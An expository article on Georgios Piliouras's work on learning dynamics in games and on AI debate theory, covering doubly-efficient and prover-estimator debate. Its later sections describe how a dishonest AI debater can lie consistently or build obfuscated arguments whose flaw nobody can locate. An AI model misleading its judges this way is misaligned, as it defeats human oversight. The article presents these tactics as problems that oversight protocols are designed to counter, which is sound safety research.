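# Georgios Piliouras on learning in games and AI debate

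## Piliouras's research on learning in games, and AI debate as a game

Georgios Piliouras is a computer scientist who studies what happens when learning algorithms play games against one another. He received his PhD from Cornell University in 2010 under Éva Tardos, according to *Georgios Piliouras*, his staff profile at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). He joined SUTD after postdoctoral posts at Georgia Tech and Caltech. He is now an adjunct associate professor there and a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he recruits for the Game Theory Team in London. Older pages, such as SCAI's *Georgios PILIOURAS* (2023), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, list him as an associate professor at SUTD. He has also written two theory papers on AI debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI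 systems whose work is too hard for people to check.

AI debate is a game, and the debaters are meant to train by playing it. Theorems about debate describe what the best strategies achieve, but learners may not find those strategies. Piliouras had worked on that kind of problem for more than a decade before he wrote about debate.

### Games, equilibrium and regret

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a payoff for every combination of actions. A player can pick one action (a pure strategy) or randomise over several (a mixed strategy). In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium, or simply equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Equilibria are unusually simple in two-player zero-sum games. Each player has at least one strategy that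 maximises the payoff they are guaranteed whatever the opponent does, and the equilibria are exactly the pairs of such strategies.

Real learners rarely know any of this at the start. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) assume players who may not know the rules, or even that they are in a game, and who only react to the payoffs they see. Such a learner's performance is usually measured by its regret, which is how much worse it did over time than the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds for a stake of 1 each, winning 40 and losing 60. If always playing the first action would have won 55 and lost 45, the learner's regret is 10 − (−20) = 30, or 0.3 per round. A "no-regret" algorithm drives regret per round to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

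Multiplicative weights is the best-known algorithm of this kind. The learner keeps a weight for every action and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by exp(η × payoff), where η is the step size, or learning rate, so actions that would have done well become more likely.

If both players in a zero-sum game have vanishing regret, their strategies *averaged over time* approach an equilibrium. People in the field often shorten this to "no-regret learning converges to equilibrium". The shortened version is wrong about what the players do from round to round, and much of Piliouras's work studies how far their play departs from it.

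### Matching pennies

Two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.5, since the opponent can exploit any bias towards heads or tails.

Now let both players use multiplicative weights with steps so small that time becomes continuous. Biologists know the resulting equations as the replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection:

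dx/dt = 2x(1−x)(2y−1)

dy/dt = −2y(1−y)(2x−1)

Player 1 drifts towards the side player 2 favours, while player 2 drifts away from the side player 1 favours. The product P = x(1−x)y(1−y) never changes, because the logarithm of x(1−x) changes at the rate −2(2x−1)(2y−1) and the logarithm of y(1−y) changes at the same rate with the opposite sign, so the two changes cancel in log P.

Because P stays constant, play that starts away from the equilibrium never gets closer to it, as measured by P. For example, a start at (0.8, 0.5) gives P = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, whereas the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5) has P = 0.0625. Play from that start cycles forever through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.8) and back to (0.8, 0.5). The time averages of the players' strategies still approach (0.5, 0.5). Over a full cycle, the log-odds of x return to their starting value, and since they change at the rate 2(2y−1),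 y must average exactly 0.5. The same argument works for x.

Actual algorithms take finite steps, which makes things worse. A step of η = 0.1 from (0.8, 0.5) leaves x unchanged, because Player 2 is balanced, but lowers y to about 0.470 and P from 0.04 to about 0.0399. A step of η = 1 from the same point, ten times as long, lowers P to 0.028, a loss about eighty times as large.

P falls for a geometric reason. Plotted by the players' log-odds, the continuous orbits are closed convex curves around the equilibrium. A finite step moves along the tangent to the current curve, and because the curve is convex, the tangent lies outside it. Every step therefore lands on a wider orbit, and play spirals outwards.

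### Cycling and divergence in zero-sum games

At the SODA conference in 2018, Mertikopoulos and colleagues presented a proof of the general form of the circling result. It covers the "follow the regularized leader" family of algorithms in continuous time. A learner in this family picks the strategy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty (the regularizer) that discourages extreme choices. Different penalties yield different algorithms, including multiplicative weights and gradient methods. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, where both players use all their actions with positive probability. In these games, almost every trajectory is recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

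The proof shows that the flow preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a ball of starting points can never shrink to a point. It also shows that a conserved quantity, which is −½ ln P in matching pennies, keeps trajectories from escaping to infinity. Together, these properties imply recurrence by a theorem of Poincaré's from 1890. The result holds even if the two players use different regularizers, and it extends to networks of players in pairwise zero-sum games.

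If the game has no interior equilibrium, players first drop the actions that no equilibrium uses, then behave as before among those that remain. Play settles at a point only when the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Yet the average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/t for all of these learners, so low regret is not evidence that play has settled.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, studied the discrete-time case. They tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the equilibrium and current play. Earlier analyses had put an upper bound on how fast this distance can grow. Bailey and Piliouras found a lower bound that is never negative, and showed that in games with an interior equilibrium, play moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary,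 where players almost never use some of their actions. In matching pennies the distance equals −½ ln(16P), and the single step of 0.1 above raises it from 0.223 to 0.225. The result also holds for unequal and even decreasing step sizes, mixtures of algorithms from the same family, and networks of players. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, likewise showed that with any constant step size, multiplicative weights converges to the boundary in games with a fully mixed equilibrium.

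In the smallest games, this hurts the players less than one might expect. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies gradient descent with a fixed step size in zero-sum games where each player has two actions. Play spirals out until, from some round on, at least one player is always on a pure strategy. This instability limits regret, because each turn of the spiral pushes the accumulated payoffs outwards by a constant amount, and turns take longer the farther out they are. T rounds therefore contain only about √T turns. Each turn adds a bounded amount of regret, so total regret grows like √T and average regret per round goes to zero. The time averages of play then converge to the exact equilibrium.

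Larger games look less benign. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) tracked the volume of a small cloud of starting points, again in the space of accumulated payoffs. Under multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, this volume grows exponentially, so tiny differences at the start (or rounding errors in a simulation) become large. Cheung and Piliouras call one consequence extremism. In rock-paper-scissors, starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium can lead both players to put nearly all their probability on one action each. The players stay there for a long time, leave, and return to such extremes infinitely often.

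Cheung and Piliouras also analysed *optimistic* multiplicative weights, which replaces the latest payoff in the update with twice the latest payoff minus the one before, a crude forecast of the next round. Under this rule, volume shrinks in zero-sum games instead of expanding, in line with earlier proofs that the rule converges to equilibrium in those games. But in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, the optimistic rule is chaotic, while volume shrinks under the plain one.

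### Beyond zero-sum games

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, PNAS, 2023) proves that at least one game has no learning rule that reaches equilibrium, for a particular meaning of "reach". The theorem covers every deterministic, continuous rule that carries the players' current strategies to their later ones, in continuous or discrete time, provided only that the rule stays put at every equilibrium. Such a rule counts as Nash convergent if there is a continuous function on the space of strategies that strictly falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of the equilibrium set. Play under a Nash-convergent rule is like a ball rolling downhill until it rests. In the game whose existence the theorem proves, no rule meets this definition.

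The proof is topological and uses a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If a Nash-convergent rule existed, all play would converge to that loop. A thin region around the loop and the entire strategy space would then both be trapping regions for the same attractor, and two such regions must have the same topological shape. But the thin region has a hole through it and the strategy space does not, so no such rule can exist.

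The theorem's significance depends on its definition of convergence. One example in the paper is a flow on a disk whose rest points are exactly the points on the rim, and every interior point moves straight up until it meets the rim. Each path ends at a rest point, but the flow still fails the paper's test. The landscape must have the same height all along the rim, yet it would also have to be lower at the top because paths lead there from the bottom. For someone who asks only that each path end somewhere sensible, the theorem is less devastating than its summary suggests.

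The theorem has other limits, most of which the paper spells out. Games with a continuum of equilibria are exceptional, and in any nondegenerate game, a rule that finds an equilibrium and then moves straight towards it will converge. But finding an equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a complexity class that most theorists believe has no efficient algorithms. Accepting approximate equilibria does not make convergence possible in general. For some fixed error, there is a set of games in which every rule that rests at all approximate equilibria fails to converge to them, and this set has positive measure, so such games are not negligible exceptions. The theorem does not apply to rules that move at random, though the simplest of them may need exponential time. The loop used in the proof cannot occur in a two-player zero-sum game, because the equilibria of such a game always form a convex set.

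Milionis and colleagues suspected that in ordinary games, where the topological obstacle to reaching Nash equilibria does not apply, computational hardness is an obstacle instead. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) states a similar idea as an "Impossibility Conjecture", which says that if every game had a Nash-convergent rule whose individual steps are easy to compute, then P would equal PPAD, and equilibria would be easy to find. The paper neither proves nor disproves the conjecture.

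*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025), a later PNAS paper co-authored by Piliouras, studies congestion games, where the players' interests are closely aligned and one would expect learning to go smoothly. A very large population chooses between two roads, and each road gets slower as more people use it. At equilibrium, a fraction b of the population takes the first road, and travel time is the same on both. Everyone learns by multiplicative weights, but people may differ in their starting beliefs and in how fast they learn.

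Whether people settle into an equilibrium depends on how fast they learn. In the simplest version of their model, everyone is alike. Suppose b = 0.3 and 20% of people start on the first road. With a learning rate of 1 (in the paper's rescaled units), the share rises to about 22%, a small move toward equilibrium. With a rate of 12, it jumps to 45%, falls to 12%, then jumps to 54%, because everyone reacts to the same underused road at once. Bielawski and colleagues proved that slow learners always converge to an equilibrium. If the two roads have different cost functions and everyone learns fast enough, the system is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, meaning that it has uncountably many starting points whose paths, taken in pairs, repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

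Even in the chaotic regime, the time-averaged share of the population on the first road converges to b. This matches an old numerical finding about the El Farol bar problem, a model of people who want to go to a bar only if it is not too crowded. Attendance in that model never settles, but it averages out at the equilibrium level. However, the average for any one type of learner may differ from its equilibrium value, and the population's average travel time is higher than at equilibrium. Continuous-time learners in the zero-sum results lose nothing on average by cycling, but here people who want nearly the same thing keep failing to coordinate, and all of them are worse off.

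### Statements on AI risk

Piliouras lists AI safety among his research areas on his homepage, along with algorithmic game theory, multi-agent learning, dynamical systems and blockchain. He says he is interested in what systems of many adapting, intelligent agents can do, and in their limitations and risks. He thinks understanding them requires solid foundations from fields such as game theory, economics, control theory and chaos theory, and must stay tied to the specifics of real applications. In an earlier interview, AI Singapore's *Understanding the Behaviour of Learning Algorithms in Zero-sum Games*, he made a related point about brains, ant colonies and economies. He said that we can model the individual parts reasonably well, but that at scale "the global emergent behaviour can, in many cases, be unexpected".

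He is also one of 44 co-authors on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues. It lists him as an advisor, in the last of five groups ordered by size of contribution, and states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so its claims can't be assumed to be his own opinions. The report does draw on his research. It identifies three kinds of failure among interacting AI agents (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, including "destabilising dynamics".

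*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes an argument similar to the theorems above. It says that asking whether a system's equilibria are good or bad is too static for agents that keep adapting, so it treats the agents' strategies as variables in a non-linear dynamical system and their learning rates as parameters. The risks then include feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt phase transitions, and the report cites several of Piliouras's papers for the claim that having more than one adaptive agent gives these more opportunity to arise. Its main real-world example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The crash shows that fast automated agents can amplify a disturbance, but it doesn't establish that chaos of the kind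 in the theorems occurred. The report also acknowledges that the theory is limited because many convergence and stability results assume that all agents learn in much the same way.

His recent talks cover both learning in games and AI debate. In April 2025 he spoke on "Scalable AI Safety via Efficient Debate Games" at a Simons Institute workshop in Berkeley (IVADO, *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, 2025). That December he gave an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop on dynamics in optimization, sampling and games (*Invited Talk by Georgios Piliouras*, 2025).

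### AI debate as a game

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output. This stops working when the output is too complex for people to judge, such as a very long proof or a large body of code. Scalable oversight methods aim to give AI systems accurate human supervision on such tasks. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe the aim as amplifying the training signal. Their motivation comes from computational complexity theory, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

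AI debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is one such method. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a limited human judge decides the reward without having to work through the whole task. Each debater has a reason to point out the weakest part of the other's case, and the hope is that the dispute narrows until it is small enough for a person to decide. The rules, called the protocol, set who says what, what the judge checks, and how rewards are computed. In the basic form, what one debater gains the other loses, so debate is a two-player zero-sum game like matching pennies.

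Debate is also a much larger game. Elad Hazan, who has written a book on regret-minimising algorithms, makes this point in the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*. The number of things a debater can say is at least the vocabulary size raised to the power of the number of words in the speech. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 100-word speech allows about 10^470 possibilities, and the multiplicative weights algorithm would need a weight for each.

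Designers of debate protocols want two guarantees, completeness and soundness, terms borrowed from the theory of proofs. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true answer succeeds against any opponent. Soundness means that a debater defending a false answer fails against a competent opponent. Either is trivial to obtain alone, since a judge could accept every answer to get completeness or reject every answer to get soundness. A useful protocol must provide both with a judge who does far less work than the debaters.

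Both guarantees concern which strategies exist, not whether training finds them. A winning honest strategy is also of little use if no real system could carry it out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 proposal had this problem, because it assumed that the honest debater could simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps.

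## Doubly-efficient debate: checking a long argument at a single step

### The 2018 theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved the first theorem about AI debate in *AI safety via debate*. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. For any problem in PSPACE, such a judge can be chosen so that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It includes perfect play in turn-limited Go and running a simulation for exponentially many steps. A judge of the same strength can solve only the problems in P when working alone, and those in NP when checking a solution offered by a single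 AI system.

One of their examples is counting the primes below 2^n. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong, and Bob picks a half to contest. Alice splits that half again, and after n rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. With n = 200, the range holds about 10^60 numbers, but the judge only follows 200 rounds of simple arithmetic and runs that one test.

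Alice, however, has to know the true count before she makes her first claim. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 10^30 here, which is too many for any real debater. They presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE.

They also noted that the halving trick works for a simulation only if the simulation is deterministic. If every step involves random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Fixing the random seed in advance makes the theorem hold, but they thought real systems were unlikely to learn the resulting protocol, and they left finding a natural one as an open problem.

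### Human judgement as a black box

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked on both problems in 2023. They wanted protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, and not much more than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. They also wanted the judge to need very little human judgement. They call such debate "doubly-efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both run efficiently. The term comes from research on delegating computations to untrusted machines.

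The paper's motivating example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example.

In their model, the task is a computation of T steps, which stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps call for human judgement, which the model treats as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what people would say, and they can lie about their predictions, while the judge consults it by asking real people. Only the judge's questions take up people's time, so the debaters' reasoning can grow very long without requiring more of it. After training, the debate still runs, but without human input, and users trust A's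 output unless B points out a flaw.

Debater A argues that the answer is yes, and B argues that it is no. Completeness requires an honest A to win a true case with probability at least c > 1/2 against every possible B. Soundness requires an honest B to limit A's chance of winning a false case to at most s < 1/2. Irving and colleagues had based their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they called an empirical matter. These two conditions restate that claim in a form that one can prove for a given protocol.

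Complexity theorists already knew how a weak machine can check a strong one. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that a polynomial-time judge can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single prover with unlimited computing power. The PCP theorem states that the solution to any NP problem can be re-encoded so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful check. Both proofs turn the computation into algebra, so that a single false claim causes errors in many places and a random test is likely to find one. Turning a computation into algebra requires a precise description of every step, which nobody has for a person's opinion of a contract clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false when computations may consult a black box.

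Suppose an AI system claims that every clause in a 10,000-clause contract is fair, but one is not. A judge who asks people about 100 clauses chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding the unfair one, and questioning the system won't help if it lies consistently. A second system that gains by exposing the lie can name the clause, and the judge then needs to ask a person only one question. Competition between the systems replaces the algebra used in the older proofs, although *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations with an oracle.

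### Two protocols for consistent judgement

Suppose first that people always give the same answer to the same question. The simplest protocol applies the halving trick to the computation. A states what the computation's full memory should contain at the midpoint. B says whether the error lies before or after that point, and they repeat the process on the half B picks. (The published pseudocode continues with the wrong half, but the proof makes the intention clear.) In 20 rounds, they narrow a million-step computation to a single step. The judge checks that each snapshot is well formed and that the last step follows the rules, which takes at most one question to the oracle.

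An honest A runs the computation once and looks up the midpoints in its record. An honest B also needs only about T steps in total, because the contested stretch halves each time. Both therefore need O(T log T) time, where O(·) hides constant factors and the log factor accounts for bookkeeping. The judge needs O(S log T) time, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses. The judge may have to read a lot, since every snapshot contains the whole memory.

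Cross-examination removes this burden. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in their *Writeup* of earlier debate research. The debaters and the judge may question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate, so a debater that lies has to keep its answers consistent across copies. With language models, this is easy to set up by running the model again or deleting the earlier messages from its context. The judge may also look up chosen parts of the debate without reading the rest.

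A now writes out all T steps of the argument. B names one step it considers wrong, along with the earlier steps on which that one depends. The judge reads these and checks the named step. A correct argument passes whichever step B names. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must not follow from the steps it depends on, because correct steps would have led to the true conclusion. An honest B finds the bad step by running the computation itself. The judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the oracle, and the number of questions stays constant.

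In the contract example, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a follow-up that Piliouras co-wrote, proves a related result about ordinary debate. For every problem that ordinary debate can decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits of the transcript, where n is the length of the question.

### When people disagree

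Human judgement is rarely so consistent. Some people will say a study has a clear flaw, and others will disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let the oracle answer at random, as if each question went to a person picked at random from a population. The computation is then random too, and it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes and below 1/3 if it is no.

The debate then goes through the computation one step at a time:

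1. A states the probability p that this step comes out as yes, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. A and B jointly draw a random number. Each side contributes a number between 0 and 1 through cross-examination, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. With contributions of 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3.
3. If the result is at most p, A records a yes, and otherwise a no.
4. B may stop the debate if A has broken the rules, for instance by misstating p. The judge then puts this one question to many people. If the share who say yes is too far from p, A loses, and otherwise B loses.
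5. If B never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

The joint draw deals with the cheat that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. If either contribution is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is also uniformly random, so A can no longer choose convenient noise. A can cheat only by misstating probabilities, which a poll can expose.

The paper illustrates the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. This plan is the computation, and the oracle judges whether a given study has a clear flaw. Suppose A states a probability of 3/4 that a person would call a certain study flawed.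 If the draw is 0.3, which is below 3/4, A records a flaw and leaves the study out. If B thinks 3/4 is wrong, it can stop the debate there, and raters see that one study. A wins if close to three-quarters of them call it flawed.

In a second version, the researcher supplies only the question, and A must also propose the plan and justify it step by step. Complexity theorists call this additional text a witness. The computation first checks each step of the plan and its justification, then carries out the plan. The same protocols apply, as long as A can produce a witness of polynomial length. This version is closer to how people use AI systems, which usually have to work out their own approach.

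### Sensitivity to small errors

Polls and predictions are never exact, and small errors can add up over a long computation. An error of 1/T at each of T steps may change the final probability by a large amount. The theorem for random oracles therefore needs a condition on the computation, called K-Lipschitz. Let O be the true oracle and O′ any other. The computation M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input x,

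|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

If every human probability shifts by at most one percentage point, for example, the final probability shifts by less than K points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the mean of a population's yes-or-no answers with their XOR, which records whether the number of yes answers is odd. Small errors in the individual answers barely move the mean, but changing a single answer flips the XOR. If 1,000 people are all certain to answer no, the XOR is 0. If each of them instead says yes with probability 0.001, the chance of an odd count rises to about 43%. That is about 430 times the change in each person's probability, so K must be at least 430. K can't be much larger than T for any computation of T steps, and the XOR comes close to that limit.

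The judge asks O(K²) questions, while carrying out the whole computation by asking people at every step would take at most T. The protocol therefore saves human effort only if K² is well below T. For a computation of a million steps, K must be far below 1,000. Ideally, K stays constant as arguments grow longer. The paper does not estimate K for the caffeine plan, and it could depend on details such as whether the plan produces an average or a verdict. An average over many studies changes little when one study drops out, but a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" can flip if the result lies near the threshold.

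The costs of the protocols are as follows.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) | always |
| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | always |
| Cross-examination, with a witness | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | always |
| Random oracle, with or without a witness | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | with probability at least 3/5 |

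With a random oracle, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. The exact numbers matter little because the honest side only has to win more than half the time, as Irving (2023) explained in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* on a forum for users of the proof language Lean. A majority vote over about 130 independent debates would raise a 60% chance of a correct verdict to roughly 99%.

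### Twenty million judgements

A constant number of questions can still be a large number. In the published protocol, a judge who has to settle an objection takes 192d² log 100 samples of human opinion, where d is 150K rounded up. The logarithm is natural, as the error bounds in the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues show. For K = 1, the total is

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

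That is about 20 million human judgements on one question. With this constant, the protocol would save human effort in the worst case only if an argument had more than 20 million judgement steps. The margin for error is also tiny. In the caffeine example with K = 1, A wins only if the raters' share is within 1/600 of A's estimate, or between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

The number is an unoptimised constant from the proof, which has the judge measure opinion to within a twelfth of a percentage point and uses a loose inequality to bound the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, which is equally standard, gives the same guarantee with 3.3 million samples. Allowing a larger margin of error reduces the number even more, because the sample size grows with the inverse square of that margin. Measuring to within one percentage point would take about 23,000 samples. That should be precise enough for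 K = 1, because errors of a few points in the human probabilities then move the final probability by only a few points, and the honest side starts almost 17 points above 50%.

The theorem has a computer-checked version in Lean 4, but it does not confirm the figure of 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that its constants differ from the paper's, and advise anyone in doubt to trust the Lean ones. The order of growth, K², is a more durable result than the 20 million. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's entry in Lean's package directory, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only questions to the oracle as time. It also takes its random numbers from outside, so it does not cover the two debaters' joint draw.

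Skilled debaters would also seldom trigger the poll. When A's estimate is accurate, a dishonest B wins at most one time in 50 by stopping the debate, but can win about one time in three by continuing. B does better by stopping only when it has almost certainly lost already. The possibility of a poll keeps A's estimates accurate, so much of the human work would seldom be needed, though debaters still learning the game would make the judge run the poll more often.

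The debaters' own computation is harder to avoid. In the proof, an honest debater estimates each probability by simulating human answers. With K = 1 and a million steps, the published constants require about 80 million simulated answers per step. A model that could state equally accurate probabilities directly would not need to sample, but the theorem does not show that training produces such a model.

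### What the debaters must be able to write down

The main limitation of these guarantees is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that a person could check in full, given enough time. Debate then reduces the checking to one step. It doesn't help when an AI system reaches a conclusion quickly but cannot turn it into a human-checkable argument of reasonable length. The 2018 model could handle exponentially long arguments that nobody writes down, but when both debaters have unlimited computing power, a dishonest one can quickly produce an obfuscated argument whose flaw would take the honest one exponential time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a model in between could keep the honest debater's computation manageable without requiring the full argument to be written out.

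They also doubt that debaters can predict human judgement as accurately as the model assumes, and ask whether an approximately correct prediction would do. Their oracle can be noisy, but they leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong on some questions. In one version of that problem, the errors can fall on any limited set of questions, and in another the set is chosen at random. A last question is what the probabilities mean. If half the raters call a study flawed, the oracle returns 50% whether they understand it equally well but disagree about what counts as a flaw, or are guessing.

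## Prover-estimator debate: rewarding honesty when nobody can find the flaw

The 2023 protocols need a debater who can write out the whole argument. Recursive debate was meant to remove that need. As in the prime-counting example, one debater splits up only the subclaim that the other disputes, so three rounds with ten subclaims each can cover an argument of 1,000 pieces while the debaters write out only 30. But this works only if the opponent can tell at every level which subclaim to attack.

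### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that an honest debater often cannot find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Barnes had run experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Irving, who had hired her, recounted the history in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk. The researchers kept changing the rules to stop tricks that helped dishonest debaters, until they found one they could not stop. The dishonest debater would build a long, plausible argument for a wrong answer, with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

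This is called an obfuscated argument. The judge can't just side with the doubter, because an honest argument may also be long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent can raise the same vague doubt about it. Theorists had already seen that bounded debaters might get stuck like this. The experiments showed that people could create the situation in ordinary language, across many questions.

Barnes and Christiano gave a logical recipe for an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement S that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "S" and "if S, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if S is false and the second if S is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether S is true doesn't know which one to attack. The dishonest debater can split each assertion again in the same way, hiding the single error among as many pieces as they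 like. In the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a code submission that puts all its logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

Factoring gives a cleaner example. Let N be the product of two different large primes, and suppose a debater claims that N is prime. The debater splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten intervals and asserts of each one that it contains no factor of N. One of the ten assertions is false, and both debaters can tell, because a fast primality test shows that N is composite. Finding out which one is false would help them factor N, and no known method factors large numbers efficiently on ordinary computers.

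### The protocol

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, still breaks claims into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover must then show that these probabilities are wrong. The description below follows the July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original.

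The prover first answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability p that the right answer is yes. A random draw comes out yes with probability p, and the prover wins a small opening stake if the draw matches its answer. Each of the d rounds then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right for the current claim, and breaks that claim into q subclaims.
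2. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false.
3. A random draw picks one combination from that distribution, and a rule agreed in advance turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover alleged that p was too low, it receives the round's stake times (verdict − p). If it alleged that p was too high, it receives the stake times (p − verdict). Otherwise it receives nothing.
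4. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. The probability that the estimator's distribution implies for it becomes the new p.

After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover again alleges an error in one direction, and the reward uses the person's judgement instead of the verdict. As in cross-examination, the prover must supply the piece of evidence in question without seeing the rest of the debate. The game is zero-sum.

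The reward in step 3 is a consistency check. On average, it equals the stake times the gap between the estimator's old probability for the claim and the probability implied by its new distribution, and it is negative if the prover got the direction wrong. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the opening stake is 1/16, the three rounds have stakes of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the human check has a stake of 1.

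### Ten intervals and one factor

In the factoring example, the estimator runs the primality test and gives the claim "N is prime" a probability of 0. The prover makes its ten assertions, one for each interval. Suppose the factor is equally likely to be in any of the intervals, as far as either debater can tell. The estimator then says that exactly one assertion is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so it gives each a probability of 0.9.

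Now suppose a person can check an interval directly, at a stake of 1. If the prover alleges that 0.9 is too low for an interval, it gains 0.1 when the interval has no factor and loses 0.9 when it has one. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Alleging that 0.9 is too high also gives 0. The prover could expect to gain only if it knew something about where the factor was. If the interval is too long for a person to check, the prover can split it into ten again. An estimator equally ignorant about the smaller intervals gives each a probability of 0.99 of containing no factor.

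This defence needs the joint distribution, because only a joint distribution can express "exactly one of the ten assertions is false, and I don't know which". Ten independent probabilities of 0.9 would imply a chance of 0.9^10, or about 35%, that no interval contains a factor. The estimator has already put that chance at 0, so a prover who alleged that 0 was too low would collect 35% of the stake on average. Lowering the probabilities doesn't help. At 0.5 each, the chance that all ten assertions are true falls to 0.1%, but the prover can then pick any interval and allege underestimation, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the next stake.

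### Stability

An estimator can also dishonestly use vague doubt against a true claim. The protocol limits this with a condition called stability. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the estimator's probabilities for the individual subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × e.

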